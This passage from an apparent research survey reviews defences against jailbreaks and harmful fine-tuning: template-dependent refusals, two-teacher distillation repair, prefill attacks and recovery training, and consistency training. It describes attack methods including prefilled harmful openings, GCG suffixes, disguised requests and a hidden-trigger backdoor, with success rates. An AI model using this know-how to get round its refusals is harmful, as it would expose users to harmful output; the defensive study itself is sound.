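Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer, to the mathematics data. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 11.0% to 0.25% with the plain template throughout, and from 15.8% to 2.5% with the safety prompt throughout. The choice of template then mattered much less, but the safety examples closely resembled the test requests.

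The researchers therefore wrote 100 requests that start like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. Even with the safety examples, the attack success rate on these was 14% when the plain template was used for both fine-tuning and testing, and 12% when the safety prompt was used for both. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 4% and 0%. With Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, the rate was 4% with the examples and 5% without them. All 100 requests ask for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour, so they test an unfamiliar format more than unfamiliar kinds of harm.

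Safety examples work better when they share the format of the other training data. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, studied customers who fine-tune a model through its provider and reword harmless questions to make it more obedient. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 with one such wording raised its attack success rate to 56.0%. Including ordinary safety examples as 10% of the data reduced this to 23.9%. When a language model first rewrote those examples in the customer's format, the rate fell to 0.0%. Accuracy on the customer's task was about the same in all three cases.

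In tests on Llama 2, models trained with the rewritten examples typically refused more XSTest questions than models trained with ordinary examples, though fewer than the original model, which refused 78%. The method also requires the provider to see the customer's data in order to copy its format.

### What remains when the safety prompt is missing

Pure Tuning, Safe Testing relies on a difference between configurations rather than removing it. Without the safety prompt, the model fine-tuned with the plain template still has an attack success rate of 11.0%. With a template that also lacks Llama 2's control tokens, the rate is 34.1%, up from 11.8% before fine-tuning. The strategy therefore does little to make refusal configuration-invariant, but it can still help the owner of a hosted model, who can enforce the safety prompt.

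The evidence also covers only fine-tuning on harmless data, as the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) notes in its classification of defences.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, do the reverse. They train with a safety prompt and test without it, because they can't assume that users of open models will add one. The two approaches are compatible because their training data has different purposes. Lyu and colleagues train models on mathematics and want to leave the safety prompt's effect intact. Latif and colleagues reward safe answers, using the prompt to ensure that the model produces some. They want the model to keep giving such answers without the prompt, much as in context distillation.

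The method made the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B safer with only 30 different training requests, and largely preserved its accuracy in mathematics. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect biases in its scoring.

### Repair with two teachers

In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes fine-tuning data that teaches a model a useful skill but also teaches it to answer harmful requests. Someone else fine-tunes a model on this data, and the model learns both. The defender has the damaged model and the original, but doesn't know the attacker's template.

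Routing-based On-Policy Distillation trains a student that starts as a copy of the damaged model. Its two teachers stay fixed during training. The safety teacher is the original model, and the task teacher is the damaged model. Each training example is labelled with its source. The student learns to match the safety teacher's probabilities for every token on examples from the harmful set, and the task teacher's on examples from the task data. Both teachers and the student read the example in the template the defender has chosen.

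The "on-policy" in the name is misleading, because the algorithm that Guo and colleagues published trains on stored examples. In Ye and colleagues' method, the student writes the text that the teacher assesses.

A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so the loss compares only the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely and treats the rest as one group. Let q be the teacher's probabilities and p the student's, and let q̄ and p̄ be the total probability each gives to the remaining tokens. The loss at one position is

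ℓ = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)] + q̄ log (q̄ / p̄)

with the sum running over the teacher's top K tokens. Suppose there are only three possible tokens at the start of a reply to a harmful request, with these made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Safety teacher (q) | Student (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a refusal | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Begins a harmful answer | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Begins something else | 0.04 | 0.10 |

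With K = 1, the loss compares the refusal token individually and groups the other two, so q̄ = 0.10 and p̄ = 0.80. Then

ℓ = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.80) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146

The full KL divergence over all three tokens is 1.170, so grouping loses little here. If training raises the student's refusal probability to 0.88, the loss falls to about 0.002. On task data the loss starts at zero, because the student and the task teacher begin as the same model. It rises only if learning to refuse changes how the student does the task.

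In a test on Llama 2, removing the task teacher lowered task accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3% but changed the attack success rate only slightly, from 20.1% to 23.0%.

### How the repairs compare

Guo and colleagues damaged Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with 1,500 harmful examples mixed into task data. The main task was to write database queries in SQL. They used three templates: a minimal one, each model's native chat template, and a custom one written by the attacker. They compared their method with four others:

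- Rollback, from *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), restores a small set of the original weights, chosen to bring back the model's internal representation of harmfulness. It then undoes some of these changes to protect the new skill.
- RESTA, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), adds a fixed "safety vector" to the weights.
- Soft-SFT is a form of fine-tuning by Qi and colleagues that gives tokens different weights, so that safety extends beyond the first few tokens of a reply.
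- SSRD trains the model's internal activations towards safe ones.

The table shows results for Llama 2 when the attacker used the custom template and the defender used one of the other two. Attack success rate (ASR) and SQL accuracy are percentages.

| Model | Native template, ASR | Native template, SQL | Minimal template, ASR | Minimal template, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
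| Two teachers | 2.3 | 61.2 | 19.3 | 48.9 |
| SSRD | 3.3 | 59.0 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Soft-SFT | 5.1 | 37.2 | 49.6 | 24.5 |
| RESTA | 47.6 | 57.5 | 66.9 | 7.8 |
| Rollback | 84.0 | 57.2 | 19.4 | 19.1 |

Before repair, the model had an attack success rate of 65.0% and SQL accuracy of 60.8%. The two-teacher method did best on all four measures, and its advantage in SQL was especially large with the minimal template.

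The two-teacher method has a smaller advantage on the other models. When the defender used the native template on Qwen2.5, the attack success rate was 11.1% with two teachers, 12.0% with SSRD and 11.9% with RESTA, and SQL accuracy differed by no more than about one point. On Gemma, SSRD had a lower attack success rate than the two-teacher method (0.9% compared with 5.1%) and was almost as accurate. In the minimal template, all the other methods still lost more of the SQL skill than the two-teacher method did on both models.

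These figures come from tests in the template used for the repair, but the damage is likely to be worst in the attacker's template. When the attacker fine-tuned Llama 2 with the minimal template, the attack success rate before any repair was 62.7% in that template but only 26.6% in the model's native one. Some of the apparent success of a repair may therefore come from testing in a template other than the attacker's.

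In another experiment on Llama 2, where the attacker had used the native template, Guo and colleagues tested their own method in both the native and minimal templates. Repair in the native template reduced the attack success rate from 62.1% to 2.4%, but repair in the minimal template reduced it only to 35.6%. Increasing the repair data from 1,500 to 6,500 examples lowered the minimal-template rate to 26.0%. The researchers conclude that more data can't solve the problem, though the rate was still falling at the largest size they tried. The experiment didn't include the other four methods, so it is unclear whether any of them would have done better.

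The researchers also don't report over-refusal. SQL accuracy shows that a model still performs its special task, but the model could have become much more likely to refuse other harmless requests.

### The original model depends on its template too

Guo and colleagues expect their method to work across templates because they think the original model's tendency to refuse is largely independent of the template. Their own measurements contradict that assumption. The table shows the original models' attack success rates in percent.

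| Original model | Minimal template | Native template | Attacker's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.6 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7 | 2.4 | 49.9 |

Llama 2 gave harmful answers about eleven times as often in the minimal template as in its native one, and Gemma gave harmful answers to half the requests in the attacker's template. A student model that copies such a teacher can also copy its dependence on the template.

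For Llama 2, after an attack and a repair in the native template, the student's attack success rates were 19.7% in the minimal template, 2.4% in the native one and 0.9% in the attacker's. The original model's rates were 18.6%, 1.7% and 0.9%. Guo and colleagues present the rise to 19.7% as evidence that changing the prompt can undo the repair. But the original model already had this weakness, so the repair seems to have succeeded in restoring that model's behaviour. The other four methods left higher rates in the minimal template, from 22.3% to 42.3%.

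The student is sometimes safer than its teacher. When the defender could use the attacker's template on Gemma, the repaired model's attack success rate was 9.3%, far below the original's 49.9%. It isn't clear why.

A natural change would be to give the safety teacher each harmful request in the teacher's native template, where it usually refuses best, and give the student the same request in several templates. The student would then learn the same refusal probabilities for that request in every template. Guo and colleagues didn't try this.

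### Separate templates for teacher and student

Budathoki and colleagues gave teachers and students different templates in some of their distillation experiments, though they were not trying to teach refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the students complied with.

| Template during distillation | Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 16.0 | 12.2 |
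| Raw text for both | 19.2 | 29.8 |
| Chat template for teacher only | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Chat template for student only | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Chat template for both | 51.4 | 39.8 |

The serious damage appeared when the student and teacher both used the chat template. Giving it only to the student raised compliance by at most two points more than giving it only to the teacher, so the results don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that the student's template is the main cause. Pairs with different templates may have shown less damage because a student learns less, whether useful or harmful, from a teacher that reads a different format. Usefulness scores for these pairs would help to test this, but the researchers report only safety results for them.

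### Testing distilled models in the other format

Training on raw text seemed to preserve refusals because the main tests used the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues also tested the student models on raw text. The table shows compliance rates on SORRY-Bench, in percent.

| Student | Test format | Before distillation | Distilled in chat template | Distilled on raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
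| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Raw text | 35.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw text | 19.9 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Chat | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Raw text | 44.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

All three students distilled on raw text became much more compliant with harmful requests in raw text, although they had barely changed in the chat template. The main tests therefore missed much of the damage, because they didn't cover raw text. When each student is judged by the format in which it was less safe, raw-text distillation was clearly safer than chat distillation only for Gemma, and slightly less safe for Qwen. The results on HarmBench are more mixed, with the Llama student distilled on raw text becoming slightly safer in raw text than it was before distillation.

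The same limitation applies to the researchers' measurements of the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Distillation on raw text left this direction almost unchanged, while distillation in the chat template shifted it substantially. But the researchers took these measurements in the chat template, so they could have missed changes that appear only in raw text.

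They advise distilling on raw text and deploying in the chat template when safety is the main concern. This protects a model only while whoever runs it uses the intended format, as with Pure Tuning, Safe Testing.

Budathoki and colleagues also removed parts of the chat template during testing to see whether particular tokens caused the damage. The table gives compliance on HarmBench in percent. Boundary tokens mark the start of the text and the end of each turn.

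| Student | Full chat template | No boundary tokens | No role labels | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before distillation | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama, distilled in chat template | 39.8 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, before distillation | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen, distilled in chat template | 30.8 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 32.8 |

No single part of the template explains the damage in every model. The distilled Llama student became safer when the boundary tokens or role labels were missing, which suggests some of its new compliance depended on the exact template used in distillation. Without role labels, Qwen was already so unsafe that distillation made no visible difference.

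The researchers also trained models on data split evenly between the two formats. Gemma gained about 91% of the extra usefulness that the chat template brings over raw text, and about 61% of the extra compliance on SORRY-Bench. Their Llama student complied with fewer HarmBench requests after mixed training (23.1%) than after training on raw text alone (29.8%), although they conclude that mixing never makes a model safer than raw text alone. These tests used only the chat template, so they don't show whether mixing formats also makes a model safer in raw text.

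## Training Llama 2 to recover from a harmful opening

Unlike a new template or system prompt, which changes the text around a request, a prefill supplies the start of the reply, so the model has to continue from words it would probably never have chosen. In 2024, Qi and colleagues explained why prefills work so well on models that otherwise refuse reliably, and tried to train Llama 2 7B to resist them. Their paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

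### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies. Let h be a harmful reply to the request x, with tokens h₁ to hₙ. Its probability is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

Suppose the first token of a harmful reply, h₁, has a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the reply has a probability of 0.9 given h₁. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if someone prefills h₁, the probability of the harmful reply rises to 0.9.

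Several experiments suggest that real models are close to this extreme. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues then prefilled refusal phrases for the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training. The prefills cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect on ordinary tests by teaching a model only to open its reply with a refusal.

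The researchers also looked for this shortcut in the token probabilities. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request. They then fed these answers to the chat and base versions of each model and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at every position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat model's predictions were nearly the same as those of the base model, which had no safety training.

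This pattern alone does not prove there is a safety problem, because other researchers have found that chat and base models also converge in the later parts of ordinary replies. Prefill tests give more direct evidence. The Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers was near zero without a prefill, 42.1% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% with the first 40.

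### Why ordinary training leaves the weakness in place

Ordinary training rarely includes a harmful opening followed by a refusal, whether people write the replies or the model writes its own. In the example above, the model would write h₁ only about once in a thousand attempts during reinforcement learning, so training could penalize the rest of the harmful reply only in those attempts.

The model also learns little from the later tokens of a refusal, according to Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Supervised fine-tuning raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, then 1 − p is 0.99. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is already under way, then 1 − p is only 0.05.

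The researchers prove a version of this for an idealised model that becomes almost certain of each later token, but real models are less certain. On 256 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had paired with refusals and harmful replies, the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave tokens a much higher probability after the first few, but that probability levelled off at around 0.5. The push from later tokens is therefore weaker in practice, but far from zero.

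*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the weak signal to position itself. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from more terms of the loss than those behind later tokens. The two explanations have different implications for training a model to refuse partway through a reply. If the signal from later tokens is weak only because they are predictable, an unexpected refusal deep in a reply should still produce a strong training signal. If position is the cause, the signal should weaken as the refusal moves deeper into the reply.

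### Safety recovery examples

A safety recovery example is a training text in which a harmful reply has begun and the model turns to a refusal. Qi and colleagues made theirs as follows:

1. They collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from earlier attempts to provoke harmful answers, with no overlap with their test sets.
2. Llama 2 7B wrote a refusal r for each request x. A copy of the model, fine-tuned to stop refusing, wrote a harmful reply h.
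3. For each training example, they drew a prefill length k. It was zero half the time, and otherwise any length from 1 to 100 tokens with equal probability.
4. They placed the first k tokens of h after the request and trained the model to continue with r.

They mixed in ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set, with replies from the original Llama 2 7B. These act as an anchor, teaching the model to keep answering ordinary requests as before. With x′ for an ordinary instruction and y′ for the original model's reply, training minimises

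α E[−log π(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where α is 0.2. In practice, each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones.

The first term measures only the probability of the refusal. The harmful tokens are context, so the model gets no reward for writing them. When k is zero, the example is an ordinary refusal, which helps preserve the model's existing behaviour.

The training text is strange because the refusal can interrupt a harmful sentence halfway through. The model initially gives such an interruption a very low probability, so training strongly raises the probability of the refusal's first token. This leaves less probability for the harmful continuation. In the earlier example, if the model learns to start a refusal with a probability of 0.95 after h₁, the rest of the harmful reply can have a probability of at most 0.05, instead of 0.9.

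The training run was small. Ten passes through 256 requests gave 2,560 safety examples, and about half of them had a harmful opening, so each prefill length appeared only about 13 times on average.

Qi and colleagues trained the finished chat model on recovery examples because they didn't have Meta's original safety data. They would have preferred to include these examples in the safety training from the start.

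### Results on Llama 2

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and in the prefill tests only a 5 counted as a success.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
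| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Recovery training cut the number of successful prefill attacks by more than 90% at every depth. The test was fair in some respects, because the requests were new and a different model had written the harmful openings. The researchers also left the system prompt empty, which generally makes prefill attacks more successful.

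All four test depths lie within the trained range of 1 to 100 tokens, so it's unclear from these results whether the model would recover from a longer opening. Within that range, depth mattered little. The rise from 2.8% to 4.5% is about six more harmful answers out of 330. This suggests that the weak signal from later tokens in ordinary training comes more from their predictability than from their position.

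The other attacks do not directly change the reply. The suffix attack uses an algorithm called GCG to search for a string that makes a compliant opening likely when added to the request. The sampling attack generates answers under many randomness settings and keeps the most harmful answer. Recovery training helped against both, which supports the idea that they too work by getting the model past its first few tokens.

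The gain against suffixes was smaller, perhaps because the algorithm searched for new suffixes against the trained model. The reported rates are close to a worst case, since they average the three most successful of ten searches. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

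Recovery training seems to have done little harm to general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, which has a judge model compare answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers ran this test with Llama 2's official safety prompt but ran the prefill tests without a system prompt, so the results don't show how helpful the model is in the setup where they measured its recovery.

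### Longer openings and harmless requests

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested recovery-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on much longer openings, taken from harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. It checked whether the model refused within 50 tokens of the opening's end. After 500 prefilled tokens, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the requests, depending on the test set. The original Gemma refused at most 1.3%.

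The researchers conclude that recovery training only moves the failure point deeper into the response. That seems too harsh, because Gemma still refused about half the requests when the opening was five times as long as the longest used in this kind of training. But the defense is far from reliable, and anyone who can prefill 40 tokens can usually prefill 500. The test also identified refusals by stock phrases, so it could miss an unusually worded refusal or count a reply that refused and then complied as a refusal.

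Recovery training helped Llama 2 much more than Gemma when the attack rewrote the request instead of the reply. The researchers tested three methods of disguising a request on 50 harmful examples. For Llama 2, recovery training cut the attack success rates from 18–58% to 2–6%. For Gemma, one rate rose from 92% to 94%, while the others fell from 70% to 60% and from 88% to 78%. A good disguise may leave no clear sign of harm in either the request or the reply, and recovery examples don't train the model to see through the disguise.

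Qi and colleagues did not test over-refusal in their 2024 paper. AlpacaEval is a poor substitute for such a test because few of its instructions look harmful. Few of the Alpaca instructions in the training data look harmful either, so the training did not specifically teach the model to keep answering harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

*Any-Depth Alignment* only partly fills this gap. It gives a refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests of 12.8% for the recovery-trained Gemma and 14.0% for the original. The 12.8% is probably a total, because the recovery-trained model's figures on seven other harmless tests almost match the original's. But the paper also describes its over-refusal measure for recovery training as an increase over the original model, which would make the total 26.8%. For Llama 2, the researchers report that recovery training increased over-refusal.

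### Whether recovery survives further fine-tuning

In an appendix, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original and recovery-trained models on several data sets, then measured how often the models answered harmful requests. They repeated the experiment with a warm-up, which gradually increases the size of the updates over the first ten steps. The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the hidden-trigger row, the fine-tuning data taught the model to answer harmful requests that contain a secret phrase, and the test requests included that phrase.

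| Fine-tuning data | Original | Recovery-trained | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9 | 55.2 | 89.4 | 51.5 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 53.9 | 44.8 | 37.0 |
| Hidden trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

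Recovery training reduced the damage from fine-tuning on harmful data but left the model unsafe. It protected the model much better against fine-tuning on harmless data, though a warm-up protected the original model nearly as well. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the original and recovery-trained models differed by 21.3 points without a warm-up and 3.2 points with one.

Qi and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless data makes Llama 2 less safe. The model is very likely to open an ordinary reply with a cheerful phrase, but replies in the new data begin directly with the answer. This mismatch causes very large updates at the opening tokens, which may also disturb the model's refusals. Ten training steps on the dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1%. A learning-rate warm-up makes these first updates smaller.

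The researchers also designed a fine-tuning objective that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens of a reply. When models were trained on harmful answers, this objective, with a warm-up, kept the attack success rate to 4.6% for the original model and 5.2% for the recovery-trained one, so combining the methods brought no extra benefit in this test. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could enforce the objective, but someone with the weights could ignore it.

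None of these tests used a prefill, so they show whether ordinary refusals survived, not whether the model could still recover from a harmful opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested recovery with a 100-token prefill. The recovery-trained Gemma refused about 90% of harmful requests before further training, but about 10% after 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

Qi and colleagues also used Alpaca instructions in their training, paired with the original model's replies, to anchor the model's ordinary behavior. They trained on these pairs and the recovery examples at the same time. A company that adapts a recovery-trained model would probably need to include some recovery examples in its data too.

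### What happens to the harm and refusal signals

A model might continue a harmful opening because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects it but doesn't refuse. Two studies from 2026 support the second explanation.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon trained a linear classifier to score how harmful a request was from the model's activations at the request's last token. A short prefill cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 63–100% to at most 5%. The requests that the models now answered still scored 0.91 to 0.98 on average, where 1 is most harmful.

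The prefill comes after the request, so it could not have changed these scores. They are informative because they were so high for requests the models went on to answer.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, followed two signals through the prefill and into the reply, one from words associated with refusal, such as "sorry", and the other from words associated with harm, such as "illegal". They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely later in the text.

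Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless conversations, while the harm signal was still above that level. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during the reply when an attack failed than when it succeeded.

Part of this decline is unsurprising, since a model in the middle of a list of instructions is unlikely to output "sorry" next. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether restoring the signal would restore refusals. They measured the strength of the model's refusal and harm signals before the prefill. Whenever the refusal signal later fell below a target based on those measurements, they added some back.

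For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 65.2% to 1.0% with a short prefill, and from 90.4% to 0.3% with a 500-token one. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 7.6%. Similar changes in random directions left the attack success rates at 49.5% and 80.5%. But in Gemma 4, random changes also cut the rates to 0.3%, so a successful repair there doesn't prove that the refusal signal was what the model lacked.

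Kwon had the same problem. Replacing the activations at the start of the reply with average ones from harmless requests restored refusals completely, presumably because any large disturbance broke the reply's link to the prefill. In a more specific test, Kwon took the difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying, and added it over the early part of the reply. This raised refusals of new harmful requests from about 0% to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

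To investigate how the prefill influences the reply, Kwon then blocked the model's attention to it during the first few generated tokens. In a base model with no safety training, this reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking a similar amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Since this model had no refusal training to suppress, most of the prefill's influence seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. In the chat version, blocking attention to the prefill raised refusals only from 3% to 24%, so the prefill must also influence the reply through other pathways.

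### What this implies for recovery training

If the model already detects the harm, recovery training only has to teach it to act on that information after a reply has begun. This could explain why 256 requests were enough to make such a difference to Llama 2.

Recovery training may also leave some of this information unused. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. With no extra training, Gemma 2 refused 79.2% to 93.6% of the requests after 500 prefilled tokens, well above the recovery-trained version's rates. But some of these refusals may reflect a general readiness to refuse. When Yang and colleagues tried the same method on Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 40.8% by their main measure, and from 6.8% to 11.6% according to a second judge.

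Kwon's results suggest why recovery might be hard to preserve. Almost all other training rewards a model for continuing its replies consistently, while recovery examples train it to break off a reply it has started. Further training on ordinary replies reinforces consistency but not recovery, which fits Gemma's rapid loss of recovery after 50 steps.

The refusal signal declines over the prefill, which also suggests that training should include long openings. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, every example with a partly written reply ended in a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse whenever its reply is already partly written. To rule that out, the training data would also need harmless requests with replies that are prefilled to the same depths and then continue normally.

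These implications remain untested because neither Kwon nor Yang and colleagues examined a model trained to recover. Measuring the refusal signal in such a model after 40, 100 and 500 prefilled tokens would show whether training keeps the signal from fading or teaches the model to restore it after it fades. Later researchers have trained newer models to resist prefills, but have mostly judged them by their replies.

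## Consistency training and wider tests against prefills

Recovery training teaches a model to break off a harmful reply that has already begun. Consistency training is more general. The developer picks a change to the input that should make no difference, such as a misleading hint, a disguise or a prefill, and trains the model to respond as it does without the change.

### The general loss

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, write the loss as

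L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here x is a request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the part of the model's response to compare, and d measures the difference. The choice of τ₁ and τ₂ determines which weakness the training addresses, and the choice of f determines where in the model the training applies.

This loss doesn't favour refusals by itself, because a model that answers every harmful request in every configuration has a loss of zero. Researchers therefore usually use the original model's response to the unaltered input as a fixed target, and keep only requests that the original model handles well.

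Some of the methods described earlier fit the same formula. Context distillation pulls a model's answers without a safety prompt towards its answers with one. Wang and colleagues' extra loss term does the reverse, pulling answers with the prompt towards answers without it, so that restoring the prompt changes the model's answers less.

Chua and colleagues introduced this kind of training for language models in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. They recorded a model's answers to questions without the suggestion, then fine-tuned the model to give the same answers with the suggestion present.

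### Matching outputs and matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied Chua and colleagues' method to refusals. It works by matching outputs:

1. The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised each one in several ways, for example as role-play or inside a long list of harmless requests.
2. The model answered the plain request x and the disguised version x′. The researchers kept only pairs where it refused x but answered x′, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.
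3. They fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data to give its refusal of x in reply to x′.

If y is the original model's refusal of x, training minimises −log π(y | x′).

Irpan and colleagues also introduced a second form, which matches internal activations and uses no replies at all. Let h(x′) be the activations for the disguised request at a given token and layer, and h₀(x) those of the original model for the plain request. Training minimises the average over tokens and layers of

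‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

The researchers compared activations only over the tokens that both inputs share at the end, because matching activations at every position had made training less stable in early experiments. This shared ending always includes at least the last control token. Leong and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the activations at such template tokens.

On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, output matching cut the attack success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table gives averages for the trained versions over two test sets of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

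| Training | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Output matching | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

Output matching prevented far more attacks than activation matching but led to more over-refusal. The output-matched model refused more readily, but it also separated harmful from harmless requests better. If safe answers count as refusals, d′, which measures that separation, is about 2.3 after output matching and 1.5 after activation matching, while c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, is about −0.4 and 0.4. These averages don't support Irpan and colleagues' suggestion that activation matching may make a model more precise in recognising unsafe requests.

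Every training example ended in a refusal, so some over-refusal was likely. The researchers left out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones so they could compare the methods in isolation, and they expected that adding them would help. The harmless test sets had only 191 requests in total, and the uncertainty ranges for 75.5% and 88.3% overlap slightly.

Irpan and colleagues expected a model to learn best from its own fresh answers, since answers from an older model could pass on outdated rules or weaker abilities. Their sycophancy results support this, but their refusal results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more of the harmless requests in one test set when it was trained on target refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

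### Practising on the model's own replies

In output matching, the target replies stay the same throughout training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write a new reply y to the disguised request at every step. The original model then scores the same reply as if it had received the plain request. For each token, training lowers

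log π(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p₀ is the original model. The difference is large when the disguise has led the model to write something that the original would rarely write in answer to the plain request. Ye and colleagues' form of context distillation uses the same comparison, with a system prompt in place of the disguise.

Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then tested on 100 others. Before training, the attack success rates of two Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b were 32%, 38% and 36%. They fell to 0%, 0% and 1% with the new method, and to 0%, 4% and 0% with fixed targets.

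A harder test used reinforcement learning to teach an attacking model to break each trained model. The attacks succeeded on about 97% of requests against the untrained models, but on about 1% or fewer after the new training. Fixed targets protected the two Qwen3 models less well.

Fixed targets also did more damage to other abilities. After training on jailbreaks with fixed targets, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three tests, which covered science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the new method preserved much more of its ability. Han and colleagues did not test prefills, so their results cover only changes to the request.

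### Why activation matching fails on prefills

Gautam and colleagues extended consistency training to prefills. They compared output matching with three kinds of activation matching: one matched the same activations as Irpan and colleagues, one matched attention weights, and one matched activations inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

The two inputs in a training pair are the same except at the end:

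| Input | Text the model reads |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | Request, opening of the assistant's turn |
| Prefilled | Request, opening of the assistant's turn, prefill |

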